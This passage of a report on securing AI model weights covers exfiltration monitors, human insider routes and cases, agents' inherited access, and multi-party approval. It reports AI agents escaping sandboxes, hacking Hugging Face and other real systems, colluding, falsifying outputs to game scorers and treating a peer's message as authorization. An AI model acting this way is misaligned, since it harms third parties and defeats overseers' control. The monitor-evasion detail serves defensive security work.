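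The method classifies single tokens and leaves it to each company to decide when the evidence justifies an alarm. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, worked out a rule for this. Their monitor first measures how often honest answers contain a mismatch of a given size. It then starts with an evidence score of 1 and multiplies it after each new answer by

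1 + λ(A − q)

Here A is 1 if the answer contains such a mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, and q is a cautious upper estimate of how often honest answers contain one. The monitor sets λ, the size of its bet, using only earlier answers. On honest traffic the score should not grow on average, so it is unlikely ever to get very high. The monitor keeps a separate score for each of seven sizes of mismatch and raises an alarm when their average reaches 200. If future honest traffic resembles the traffic used for calibration, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs.

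In simulations with four models, the monitor caught every thief who did not know the seed, typically after 6 to 14 answers, and never raised a false alarm. Thieves who knew the seed could deviate only when choosing between nearly tied tokens, where honest servers also deviate. With one model, the monitor still caught all of these thieves when they leaked 0.026 bits per token. With another, it caught none within 250 answers at 0.03 bits per token, because that model's honest answers contained more large mismatches.

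If a daily output of 1 TB of text is about 250 billion tokens, a leak of 0.03 bits per token comes to just under 1 GB a day. At that rate, copying out a 4-bit version of a 1 TB model would take about nine months, even if every answer carried hidden data. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues accept that small secrets could still get out, and a 168 MB adapter would take only a few hours.

They also tested the earlier token classifier as an alarm that goes off at the first token it rates as dangerous. The alarm went off on at least 98% of honest streams and missed every thief who did not know the seed. Rinberg and colleagues had not proposed this use, but the result is a reason for companies to avoid it.

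This kind of monitoring is probably more useful against outside hackers than against some insiders. Rinberg and colleagues assume that the thief controls the server that answers customers, but cannot alter the logs, interfere with the verification server or predict which answers it will check. They also assume the thief has no other way to take the weights, such as carrying off a disk. These assumptions may well hold for a hacker who has broken into one server, but not for an engineer who maintains both, so a company that adopts the method should have different people run the two servers.

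## Employees, contractors and partners as insiders: routes, motives and cases

Output limits and server checks depend on the engineers who run them. An outsider who wants a model may therefore find it easier to recruit or threaten one of those engineers than to defeat the technical controls. RAND's 2024 report on model weights describes five ways to attack a company through its people.

### Five routes through people

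An attacker's simplest route is to bribe an employee, ask one for a favour, or find one who already wants to help because of a grudge or a cause. Ana Montes spied for Cuba from inside the US intelligence community for well over a decade because she opposed American policy in Central America. Robert Hanssen of the FBI claimed he spied only for money.

The employee may not know whom they are helping. A foreign agency can pose as anyone, and RAND points out that it can choose a story to suit the employee's beliefs. It might tell someone who thinks AI progress should slow down that the files will help slow it. Others might accept money to try out a new product without realizing it is a bribe. The disguise also protects the agency, because an employee who reports the approach cannot say who was behind it.

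An attacker can extort an employee by threatening them or their family with violence, arrest or financial harm. The attacker can also create leverage, for example by persuading the employee to copy a harmless-looking file, then revealing that this was a serious breach and threatening to report it unless the employee keeps cooperating.

Candidate placement means training people before they apply for a job. It is expensive, but many companies look for similar qualifications, so a state can prepare its agents long before it picks a target.

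Organizational leverage targets the company instead of an individual, and the company may never realize it has happened. An investor or business partner gains influence and uses it to get access, perhaps by promoting a collaboration with another institution whose software the company has to install.

The last route is what RAND calls organizationally approved access, in which some or all of a company's executives knowingly let an outsider in, often secretly and for payment. Internal approval rules offer little protection against this, because the executives may control them.

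RAND's experts estimated how likely a single operation by each route is to succeed against an average technology company with only basic security. An operation counts as successful if it directly helps the attacker steal weights, even if the attacker needs other methods to complete the theft.

| Route | Amateurs and opportunists | Crime syndicates and insiders | Leading state agencies | Top-priority state operations |
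|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribes and cooperation | up to 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% | over 80% |
| Extortion | up to 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% | over 80% |
| Candidate placement | up to 20% | up to 20% | 40–60% | over 80% |
| Organizational leverage | up to 20% | up to 20% | 40–60% | over 80% |
| Organizationally approved access | up to 20% | 20–40% | 40–60% | over 80% |

These figures are rough because the experts' answers about human routes varied widely. Still, they rated a criminal group about as likely as a leading state agency to succeed with bribes or threats. RAND describes such a group as ten experienced professionals with up to $1 million to spend. Planting an employee or buying influence over a company takes more patience and money, which mostly limits those routes to states.

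### Documents and conversations

In the best-documented case at an AI company, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal cloud account in 2022 and 2023. The documents described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. Ding had legitimate access to the material. He pasted it into a note-taking app on his work laptop and saved the notes as PDFs, which helped him avoid detection. During this time he took a senior role at one Chinese technology company and founded another.

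In December 2023, more than 18 months after the uploads began, Google noticed a new one and found the earlier ones when it searched its records. According to prosecutors, a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at an American office while Ding was in China. A federal jury convicted him in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. RAND's 2026 report on algorithmic insights cites the indictment, without naming him, as an example of the risk from former employees. But he copied the files while he still worked at Google, so the case is at least as much an example of the risk from current employees.

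Xuechen Li was an early engineer at xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. xAI sued him in August 2025, alleging that he copied confidential files from his work laptop to his own storage shortly before leaving for a job at OpenAI. xAI says it discovered the copying in a review of its logs and that Li admitted it in writing. In September 2025 a federal judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. This account comes mainly from xAI's side of the civil suit, and xAI has not publicly accused him of taking a model's weights.

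In the most recent case, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder on September 30, 2026, plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Someone had hidden it in toilet paper about two days earlier, and its contents were encrypted. Prosecutors have charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who joined OpenAI in July 2025, with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. They say security cameras showed him on several dates near the room, which he was not authorized to enter.

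Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), a summary of the prosecutors' press release, gives more of the alleged evidence. On October 5, Alfozan allegedly entered the room and seemed to look behind the television. The same day, security staff opened an unattended bag in another room and found a second, similar recorder with his wallet and identification. He had also allegedly used a workplace tool to look up meeting rooms and calendars, and asked a chatbot about building a recording device.

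Prosecutors later claimed that he had Saudi backing, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI Employee Accused of Planting Device Had Saudi Backing* (2026). They also allege that a Saudi military official bought the plane tickets that the engineer's wife and infant son used to leave the country, CBS News reports in *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026). His lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" and said that the engineer's own one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia was prepaid, Forlini reports in *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'* (2026).

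OpenAI fired Alfozan, and a judge kept him in custody on October 19, according to EconoTimes' *Judge Keeps Former OpenAI Engineer Alfozan in Custody in Recorder Case* (2026). His trial is set for January 20, Constantin reports in *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (2026). He is presumed innocent, and the foreign backing in particular remains an allegation by prosecutors.

Researchers quoted in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) say the case shows that AI companies need tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. That seems right, but the controls would have to cover rooms as well as files. If the allegations are true, Alfozan needed access only to the building. RAND's SL3 benchmark includes thorough sweeps for unauthorized devices, perhaps monthly. OpenAI did well to find this recorder in two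 days, since a monthly sweep would typically have left it in place for about two weeks.

### Changes to Grok's instructions

An insider can change how a product behaves without stealing anything or fine-tuning the model. One way is to edit the system prompt, the written instructions that the company adds to every conversation. In February 2025, users found that Grok's system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee who had made the change without asking anyone.

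In May 2025 Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had made an unauthorized change to the prompt and bypassed its review process. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees from changing them without review and set up a 24-hour monitoring team. It did not name the person responsible in either case, and no criminal charges are publicly known.

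In both cases, the person needed only permission to edit a text file on a live system. Users spotted the changes quickly because they affected a public product and, in May, made it behave bizarrely. A subtler change to an internal model could easily have lasted longer.

### Partners and contractors

The weights of Meta's LLaMA models leaked in 2023, presumably through someone Meta had approved to receive them. Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion parameters, that February and offered the weights to researchers who applied. About a week later, somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Nobody has publicly identified the leaker or brought charges. Meta asked websites to remove copies but could not recall those that people had already downloaded.

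The French company Mistral had a similar leak in January 2024, when an anonymous user uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model to Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Other users noticed that it resembled Mistral's. Mistral's CEO, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an old model. The company did not demand its removal, and no prosecution is publicly known. The copy was quantized, meaning it stored each weight in fewer bits, but people still found it useful. This supports RAND's advice to base output limits on a compressed copy of the model.

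In April 2026, news reports said that a small group of unauthorized people had used Claude Mythos Preview with help from someone who worked for an Anthropic contractor. Anthropic had restricted the model because of its hacking abilities, and said it was investigating possible access through an outside vendor's systems. The reports described people querying the model, not copying its weights. Unauthorized queries are still serious when a model's answers can help with cyberattacks, but the company can at least cut off access.

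Under RAND's security benchmarks, a developer at SL3 gives no third-party service access to the weights, and at SL4 it bans all third-party access. Such a ban would have prevented the LLaMA and Mistral leaks, but only by stopping the companies from sharing the models at all. Meta wanted outside researchers to study LLaMA's weights, which they could not have fully done through a chat window. For a dangerous model, it would be safer to let outsiders work on the developer's own machines through one of the restricted interfaces.

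### Whether an employee has stolen a frontier model

No employee is publicly known to have stolen the weights of a closed frontier model. The closest cases are the leaks of LLaMA and the Mistral model, but Meta and Mistral had already sent out copies, and Mistral described its model as old.

This is some evidence that such thefts are not common. If a disgruntled employee had posted a leading model online, everybody would probably know. But it is weak evidence about espionage, because a spy would keep the weights private and the company would still have its own copy. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the advanced state operations they knew of had never become public. Google, one of the world's most capable technology companies, also took over a year and a half to discover Ding's uploads.

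### Why know-how is harder to contain

Ding's documents and the conversations in OpenAI's conference room fall under what RAND calls algorithmic insights, the techniques, methods and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. RAND treated these separately in July 2026, in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. They can be very valuable. RAND's researchers note that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models about every eight months.

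RAND's earlier benchmark could require companies to keep weights on servers and off laptops, but no equivalent rule is possible for a training method that appears in code, design documents and chat messages, and that dozens of researchers remember. A secret's value also has little to do with its size. Attention, the mechanism behind the transformers that nearly all current language models use, is simple enough that someone could have leaked it in an overheard phone call.

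Output limits don't help either. With a cap of 400 KB an hour, stealing a large model would take decades, but a thief could still take more than 100 pages of plain text every hour.

For the 2026 report, RAND consulted 20 experts and listed 44 ways to steal know-how. These include three human routes missing from the 2024 list:

- Seduction: an agent starts a romantic or sexual relationship with an employee to get information or lasting access.
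- Former employees: people take what they remember to a new job, sometimes without recognizing that it is secret.
- Elicitation: somebody steers a friendly conversation so that a researcher reveals more than they intended.

Elicitation costs very little and should work especially well on AI researchers, who value open discussion and often meet at conferences and parties. The experts thought even amateurs could feasibly exploit former employees, whereas in 2024 they had given amateurs little chance of getting weights through any human route.

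Stolen know-how is less immediately useful than stolen weights. Someone who steals a training method needs computing power, data and skilled engineers to use it, but can then apply it to every model they build. A lone insider or small group would therefore gain more from weights, while a state with its own AI industry might prefer the know-how.

RAND's main defence is compartmentalization, dividing secrets so that few people know all of them. At the second of its five levels for protecting know-how, teams share sensitive research only with those who need it. The third level adds documented compartments with their own access lists and confidentiality agreements. The fourth separates the compartments with encryption, so that an agent who has joined the company can reach only one area. At the fifth, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, all of the most secret work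 happens at approved sites, and some staff might live there.

Measures like these would hurt research, because good ideas often come from people who know several areas. The experts largely agreed that the stricter levels would be costly and necessary against the strongest states. They disagreed about whether the secrets at a given company are worth the disruption. RAND leaves that choice to companies and says a company might reasonably protect its weights at the fourth level and its know-how at only the second. This split seems sensible for preventing unsanctioned variants, since nobody can fine-tune a model with know-how alone.

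### Vetting and insider-threat programs

RAND's SL3 benchmark calls for background checks on all employees, and for extensive screening every six months of those with access to the weights or other sensitive systems. A single check at hiring would miss someone who later falls into debt, grows angry with the company or receives threats. But Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* describes Alfozan as a product team engineer. If he had no access to sensitive systems, the six-monthly screening would not have covered him.

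The benchmark also includes training employees to recognize and report suspicious behaviour. RAND cites a US Defense Department study of cases from 1985 to 2017, which found that in almost 40% of cases where an employee was convicted of taking information, people had noticed worrying or changed behaviour before the arrest.

That figure is a good reason to make reporting easy, but it does not show that reports would identify thieves accurately. It covers only people who were caught and convicted, mostly in settings very different from an AI company, and it leaves out honest employees who behaved similarly. If a company has 2,000 employees, one of whom is a thief, and 2% of the honest ones do something worrying each year, about 40 honest people would attract attention. The thief would also attract attention in 40% of cases, so each person reported would have only about a 1% chance of being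 the thief. A report should therefore lead to a discreet check of what the person has accessed rather than an accusation.

At the stricter SL4, RAND suggests that people with direct access to weights go through a program like the one the US military uses for staff who handle nuclear weapons, which includes some monitoring of employees. It also suggests occasional integrity tests. RAND says nobody knows how well these tests predict misconduct, though some kinds of test seem to deter it.

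For know-how, the second level includes formal procedures for people who leave. The third adds screening of new hires, spot checks and software to monitor for unusual user behaviour. The fourth requires employees to report relationships, follow strict rules on foreign travel and submit publications for review. They must also take holidays and rotate duties, because a scheme that depends on one person may be discovered when somebody else does the job.

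### Discrimination, surveillance and whistleblowing

Vetting can easily turn into discrimination. Many researchers at American AI companies were born abroad, and the cases of Ding and Alfozan may tempt managers to treat Chinese or Saudi colleagues as suspects. The US Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a program against Chinese espionage, in 2022 after critics argued that it cast suspicion on people of Chinese descent. A company that drives away foreign researchers would also lose talent it needs.

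Foreign states can threaten some employees more easily than others. RAND cites reports that Russia threatened to kill the families of Ukrainian intelligence officers to make them spy, and that China intimidates people across the world. Supporters of stricter vetting can point to this risk, but it is an argument for helping employees who have relatives within reach of such a state. If they would lose their job for reporting a threat, they have a strong reason to keep quiet. Nationality is also a poor guide to loyalty, since Montes and Hanssen were both Americans.

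Applying the same checks to everyone with the same access, and judging them by their conduct, would be fairer and probably more effective. This is harder at the top level for know-how, where RAND proposes that only people with government clearance or an equivalent check should see certain secrets. American security clearances normally require citizenship, so most foreign researchers would need the equivalent check.

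Software that monitors staff for unusual behaviour can record a great deal about people who have done nothing wrong, and rules about relationships and social media reach into their private lives. Employees who feel distrusted may leave or become the disgruntled insiders that the company fears. RAND argues that restricted interfaces to the weights reduce the conflict between security and productivity. They should also reduce the need for surveillance, because a researcher who cannot copy the weights out needs less supervision. A company can then monitor use of the weights and tell employees that it does so, which RAND expects to deter some misuse. Companies have no similar way to reduce the surveillance needed to protect know-how, which may be the best argument against trying to protect all of it.

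Insider-threat programs may also discourage whistleblowing, because a company could use monitoring to find out who talked to a journalist or regulator. OpenAI employees have reportedly warned for years about lapses in the company's security. RAND's 2026 report puts whistleblower protection at its second level, before the formal insider-threat program at the third. That order is sensible, but the protection covers only security concerns, and employees might want to report other problems too.

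Strict controls on weights should do little harm to whistleblowers, but strict controls on documents and conversations could easily silence them. Someone who wants to show that a company ignored a safety problem needs emails, test results or their own testimony, and almost never needs the weights.

Whistleblowers may also be the only real defence against approved access, where executives let the outsider in. At SL4, RAND wants employees to have clear instructions for going outside the company, for instance to the FBI, to report suspected access if a senior official is involved. An insider-threat program that reports only to the executives involved would be useless here, and they could use it to identify the employee who objected.

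## How AI agents come to hold access, and what they have done with it

Companies usually vet people before giving them access to anything important, but an AI agent can get the same access in seconds, when an employee starts it and gives it a task.

### From a researcher's account to a training job

Suppose a researcher asks an agent on a work machine to test whether a new training method makes a model less likely to flatter its users. Unless the company gives agents their own accounts, the agent runs under the researcher's account and can open every file the researcher can. These files often include access tokens, strings of characters that prove a user's identity to other systems.

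The agent then reads the team's code and documents to learn how earlier experiments worked. It could hardly do the job without this, but the documents may also describe where the company keeps its checkpoints and how its approval rules work.

The agent writes a training script, picks a checkpoint and a dataset, and submits the job to the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to chips. The scheduler checks that the researcher may use the chips and runs the job, often under a separate account that can read checkpoints and save new ones. An agent may therefore be able to fine-tune a model even if neither it nor the researcher can open the weight file.

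An AI agent gets this access through permissions that somebody gave to a person, perhaps years before research agents existed, so nobody at the company has to decide that an AI model should have it. Any agents it starts to help with the work may inherit the permissions too.

How much an agent's access matters depends on what people check. A reader of *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans*, a post about security at AI companies, described the usual arrangement for coding agents. An employee gives the agent a task, reviews its code and submits the code for colleagues to review, so the employee remains responsible for it. But a research agent that submits its own jobs overnight may finish training a model before anyone reads the script.

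Some agents don't act for any particular employee. OpenAI said in an August 2026 technical report that many agents on its research systems used one shared login to install software. A record of a shared login's use doesn't show which agent did what.

### Agents whose job is to fine-tune models

Anthropic has tried giving agents the work of an alignment researcher. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had agents look for ways to train faults out of models. The agents reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

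The agents worked on small open models, whose weights anyone can download. This was the most important limit for weight security, because even if an agent had copied every file or trained a thoroughly malicious model, it would have produced nothing that an outsider couldn't make from the same download.

That limit will probably be hard to keep. A method that works on small models is useful to Anthropic mainly if it also works on Claude, and someone has to fine-tune Claude to find out. People could do that fine-tuning, but if agents are better at devising the methods, researchers will want to let them do it too. An agent with permission to train a model to be less deceptive could use the same permission to make it more deceptive.

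### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran them as agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents were not supposed to have internet access, but they escaped the sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

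The agents were trying to cheat. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, some of which may be impossible. Of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, 93% were among those 198.

Researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but they expected the scoring program to reject answers obtained by cheating. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the program did not check for cheating, so they gained nothing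 from the attack.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one. They obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Later, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data or its products.

One warning came in late May, when an OpenAI team noticed an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet. Another came on June 27, when staff linked suspicious network activity to the same hacking test but decided that the test could continue. OpenAI connected the attack to its own models only on July 20, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

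OpenAI then stopped the test, cut research systems off from the internet and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. It also delayed its next model, Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of models' reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, uses tools in training or testing.

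OpenAI reports no theft of weights, though it doesn't explicitly rule one out. It treated the weights of the research model and related models as dangerous, and had locked them down by July 23. It later moved the checkpoints into restricted storage, removed the copies researchers had been using and began changing the encryption keys. It also stopped training and running models derived from the model mainly responsible for the incident. On July 29, staff shut down another running checkpoint from the same family that they had missed earlier.

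The weights were also part of the cause. During the research model's reinforcement learning, agents had sometimes cheated by probing the systems around them and been rewarded for it. OpenAI found that this behaviour became more common during one of the runs that produced the model. The model learned this unwanted habit from training that OpenAI had approved, not because anyone had tampered with the weights.

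### Anthropic's three cases

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. It found six in which Claude had broken into the real systems of three organizations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company that ran the test environment.

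In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from one company and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. It eventually recognized that the company was real but continued. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real computers ran within about an hour. One of the computers belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from that computer to get further into the company's systems. Mythos 5 had reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. In the last run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

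The newest model behaved best, but Anthropic warns against drawing much from three uncontrolled cases. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first evidence and informed the organizations it could reach. It plans to monitor test records continuously and check its vendors more rigorously. These cases did not put the weights at risk, because the tests ran on separate machines with no access to Anthropic's sensitive internal systems and Claude did not try to copy itself out.

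Axios reports that Meta has also disclosed that its models hacked real systems during testing.

### Visits to government websites

In September, OpenAI said its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways (Associated Press, *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites*, 2026). DiMolfetta reports in *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (2026) that the agents accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and tried to hack a Department of Education website.

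The harm seems to have been slight. In *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) searched public records of web traffic and found two crude, failed hacking attempts, one against an Education Department website and one against Canada's national library and archives. Agents also probed many other government sites aggressively, sometimes in violation of their rules. But the researchers found no agent in these records that had obtained anything the public couldn't already see.

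Earlier that month, Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) had reported that OpenAI's agents used more than ten previously undisclosed websites to exchange unauthorized messages, activity that did not amount to hacking. These reports concern websites and data, not model weights. OpenAI's main response so far is an extensive review of how its agents use the internet during training and testing. Its CEO said in September that the review was ongoing.

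### Misuse, mistakes and aims of their own

An agent can do harm because a person misuses it, it makes a mistake, or it pursues an aim nobody gave it.

None of these companies reports that a person directed the attacks. Misuse is still a serious risk for weights, because an employee who doesn't know how to fine-tune a model can ask an agent to do it. The agent might refuse, but an employee with access to a helpful-only model could use that instead.

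Anthropic's cases look mostly like mistakes. Claude attacked targets that its instructions had led it to treat as simulated, and Anthropic saw no evidence that any of the models was pursuing its own goal. An agent with access to weights could also make a more ordinary mistake, such as saving a dangerous checkpoint in a folder that the whole company can read.

OpenAI's agents are harder to classify. They were trying to score highly on the test, which is roughly what they had been trained to do. But METR found that agents joined the attack despite recognizing that it was unethical and outside their task. Some abandoned their own tasks to collect credentials for the group, and others risked failing theirs to run experiments for it. This was more than a mistake, but far short of a model secretly planning to copy its own weights.

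The right defence depends on the cause. Limiting who can start agents helps prevent misuse, and Anthropic thinks that clearer instructions about which systems were off limits might have prevented its incidents. Neither measure does much to stop an agent that understands the limit and looks for a way around it.

### How agents differ from human insiders

Agents work much faster than people. At Hugging Face, agents went from running code on one machine to controlling parts of several clusters in under 13 hours, while Linwei Ding copied files from Google for about a year. A weekly review of who has used the weights might catch an employee who copies them slowly, but an agent could finish long before the review.

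AI agents are also much more numerous than human employees. *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI* argues that they combine the hard parts of managing risk from employees, who are few but need broad access, and from customers, who are many but can each be tightly restricted. A company may soon have a great many agents that need broad access.

A company can start far more agents in a day than it can hire people, and with enough agents even very rare misbehaviour becomes routine. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 amount to about one in 23,500. At that rate, a company that ran 10,000 agents a day would have an incident every two or three days. The rate for ordinary research is probably very different, since these agents were told to hack something.

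Copies of a model also share its faults. Of 533 agents that were already exchanging messages before the attack on Hugging Face, over 90% quickly joined in. A person who tried to recruit that many colleagues would very likely be reported by one of them. OpenAI quotes agents that refused on ethical grounds and says that some tried to stop the transfer of private data, but mentions none that alerted a person. This is a reason to be cautious about using one copy of a model to supervise another.

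Shared faults also make the response more disruptive. One reader of the post on internally deployed AI pointed out that a company with 100 software developers can fire a reckless one and lose 1% of its team. If 100 agents run on the same model, any fix has to affect them all. But a fix that works for one copy should work for the others, whereas a company can't retrain its whole workforce overnight.

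Deterrence works poorly on agents because they have no careers to lose and someone may run them again the next morning. An employee who tests the company's defences risks dismissal or prison, so most never get a second try. The possibility of detection led many of OpenAI's agents to research how to falsify the records of their actions. METR found false command outputs in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, although these were all small tests. The agents seemed to be trying to fool the automated scorer, and Greenblatt notes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

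Agents can be remarkably easy to redirect with false instructions, though people fall for them too. An agent reads code, documents and messages as part of its work, and any of them might contain text that it treats as an order. During the July attack, one agent hesitated because it had no permission to harm a real company's systems. Another agent posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorization. An attacker who wanted a company's agents to start a particular training job could plant a similar message in a file that many of them read.

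A company's biggest advantage is in testing, because it can repeat a staged temptation thousands of times and read the model's reasoning each time. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task. The rate fell more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. A company can therefore use testing to find the problem and learn what reduces it, but it can infer little from a product's good result about how the same model would behave in a research environment without those protections.

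Test results also depend on whether the model thinks the situation is real. Mythos 5 mistook a real attack for an exercise. If a model can make that mistake, its behaviour in staged exercises may be a poor guide to its behaviour in real work, especially if it sometimes recognizes that the exercises are staged.

### Whether "insider" is the right word

Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, wants governments to treat misaligned models (those with goals people didn't intend) as insider risks. Its memo *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix et al., 2026) starts from the US government's definition of insider risk, which covers harm done "wittingly or unwittingly". AI models now have authorized access to classified networks. In experiments, they have leaked information, sabotaged work and tried to copy their own weights. The memo concludes that the risk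 from models can be "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people.

Most insider-risk programs refer to "a person" or "personnel", so they may not cover models. Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing models in the settings where they will work, monitoring them continuously, and adding controls that hold even if a model tries to evade them. They concede that misbehaviour in contrived experiments doesn't prove models will misbehave in real use. Their memo is about government agencies and contractors, but the same reasoning applies to an AI company whose agents can start training jobs.

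The argument is strong partly because, like Satya Nadella's, it doesn't depend on models being malicious. But "functionally indistinguishable" overstates how similar agents are to people. They differ in speed, numbers and response to punishment, and a program that simply added agents to the list of staff wouldn't account for those differences.

Several readers of *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI* rejected its comparison of AI agents to human insiders. One, who saw AI as the next step in automation after scripts and macros, thought that calling it an employee misunderstands how IT departments already manage risk. Another argued that people need broad access partly because they get bored and want to see the bigger picture. An agent, the reader said, can repeat one small step a thousand times and ask for permission each time, so a company can give it far less access. On this view,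 the word "insider" is harmful because it encourages companies to give agents an employee's privileges.

The post itself makes nearly the opposite complaint, that security staff at AI companies tend to picture agents as outsiders who use a few locked-down tools, when agents will need wide access to do an engineer's or researcher's job. The author is unsure about this. One reader added that companies will be tempted to build agents that do everything, because they are cheaper and easier to use. Another replied that human developers would also work faster with full control of the live systems, yet most companies don't give it to them.

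This disagreement is mainly about how much access an agent needs to do useful work, which probably varies by task. An agent that compares training methods may only need permission to submit jobs, while one that debugs the training code may need nearly as much access as its human colleagues. A developer can count both agents as insiders without giving both an employee's permissions.

The July incident complicates both sides' arguments. OpenAI had treated its test agents much like outsiders, giving them isolated machines and few tools, yet they still gained administrator access to a research cluster. Restricting an agent's tools is not enough if those tools are insecure. But the agents had to break through several barriers to get that far, and an agent running on a researcher's own account might have had much of that access from the start.

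## Requiring several people to approve access

An AI agent that runs on a researcher's account can do whatever the researcher could do alone. Multi-party authorization requires two or more people to approve a sensitive action, so a single account is no longer enough. RAND's SL3 benchmark includes this requirement and also bans standing access, so people have to renew their permissions periodically.

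In 2025 Anthropic described a system in which employees who need access to weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorization at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. OpenAI also requires several people to approve access to unreleased weights, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*.

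### From request to expiry

Suppose an engineer needs to copy a model's weights to a new data centre. RAND would let only 20 people make copies, so the software first checks that the engineer is one of them. The engineer then states which checkpoint to copy, how many copies to make, where they will go and why. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and other engineers at Google, recommends tying such reasons to a numbered ticket that software can look up, so that nobody can get access by typing a random number.

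Under RAND's rules, several people, including a key executive such as the chief information security officer, have to approve each copy of the full weights. Security staff also review the request before the copying starts, and they should check that the new data centre has the same access controls as the old one. The engineer gets permission for a fixed number of copies, and the company monitors and records the copying. RAND doesn't say how long the permission should last, but Google typically grants temporary access to its live systems for less than a day. After the copying, somebody should confirm that no extra copies exist.

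A fine-tuning job is harder to fit into these rules. RAND requires a security review for direct use of the weights, but a job run through a restricted interface may not count as direct use. A sensible request would list the starting checkpoint, the dataset, the training code, the computing budget and who will be able to run the resulting model. The approver should understand the experiment but not report to the person asking. They would mainly check whether the data fits the stated purpose, since examining training data is one of the better ways to catch a concealed loyalty in the model.

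The scheduler would then run that job with that data and nothing else, and save the new weights in a restricted folder. When the job ended, it would lose permission to read the original checkpoint, and the company would either register the new variant or delete it. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes a similar system for ordinary software. A job's settings go through the same review as code, and the job gets its credentials only if it complies with the service's policy. The policy check applies even if the person who starts the job has permission to start it.

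An engineer who wants to change the code that guards the weights has to propose an exact edit. At SL3, at least two people must approve it, and nobody should be able to bypass this approval by forcing the change through or editing the files directly. RAND's wording leaves open whether the engineer can be one of the two. Excluding the engineer would be safer, because an attacker would then need three people.

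At SL4, changes to the interface code also have to wait at least 24 hours between proposal and final approval, so that more people can see and block them. RAND wants to guard against an attacker who controls several employees' devices and could otherwise propose and approve a malicious change overnight. The delay looks even more useful now that AI agents can get through a company's systems overnight, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Counting only working days would make sense, because a change proposed on a Saturday could otherwise take effect before anyone reads it.

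Each approval covers one version of the code, so any further edit needs a new request. Google also checks at least once a day that running jobs still comply with their policies, which can catch code deployed under an emergency procedure.

### Fewer people, for less time

RAND's caps of 100 people for output-limited access, 50 for direct access and 20 for copying add up to 170 people if the groups don't overlap.

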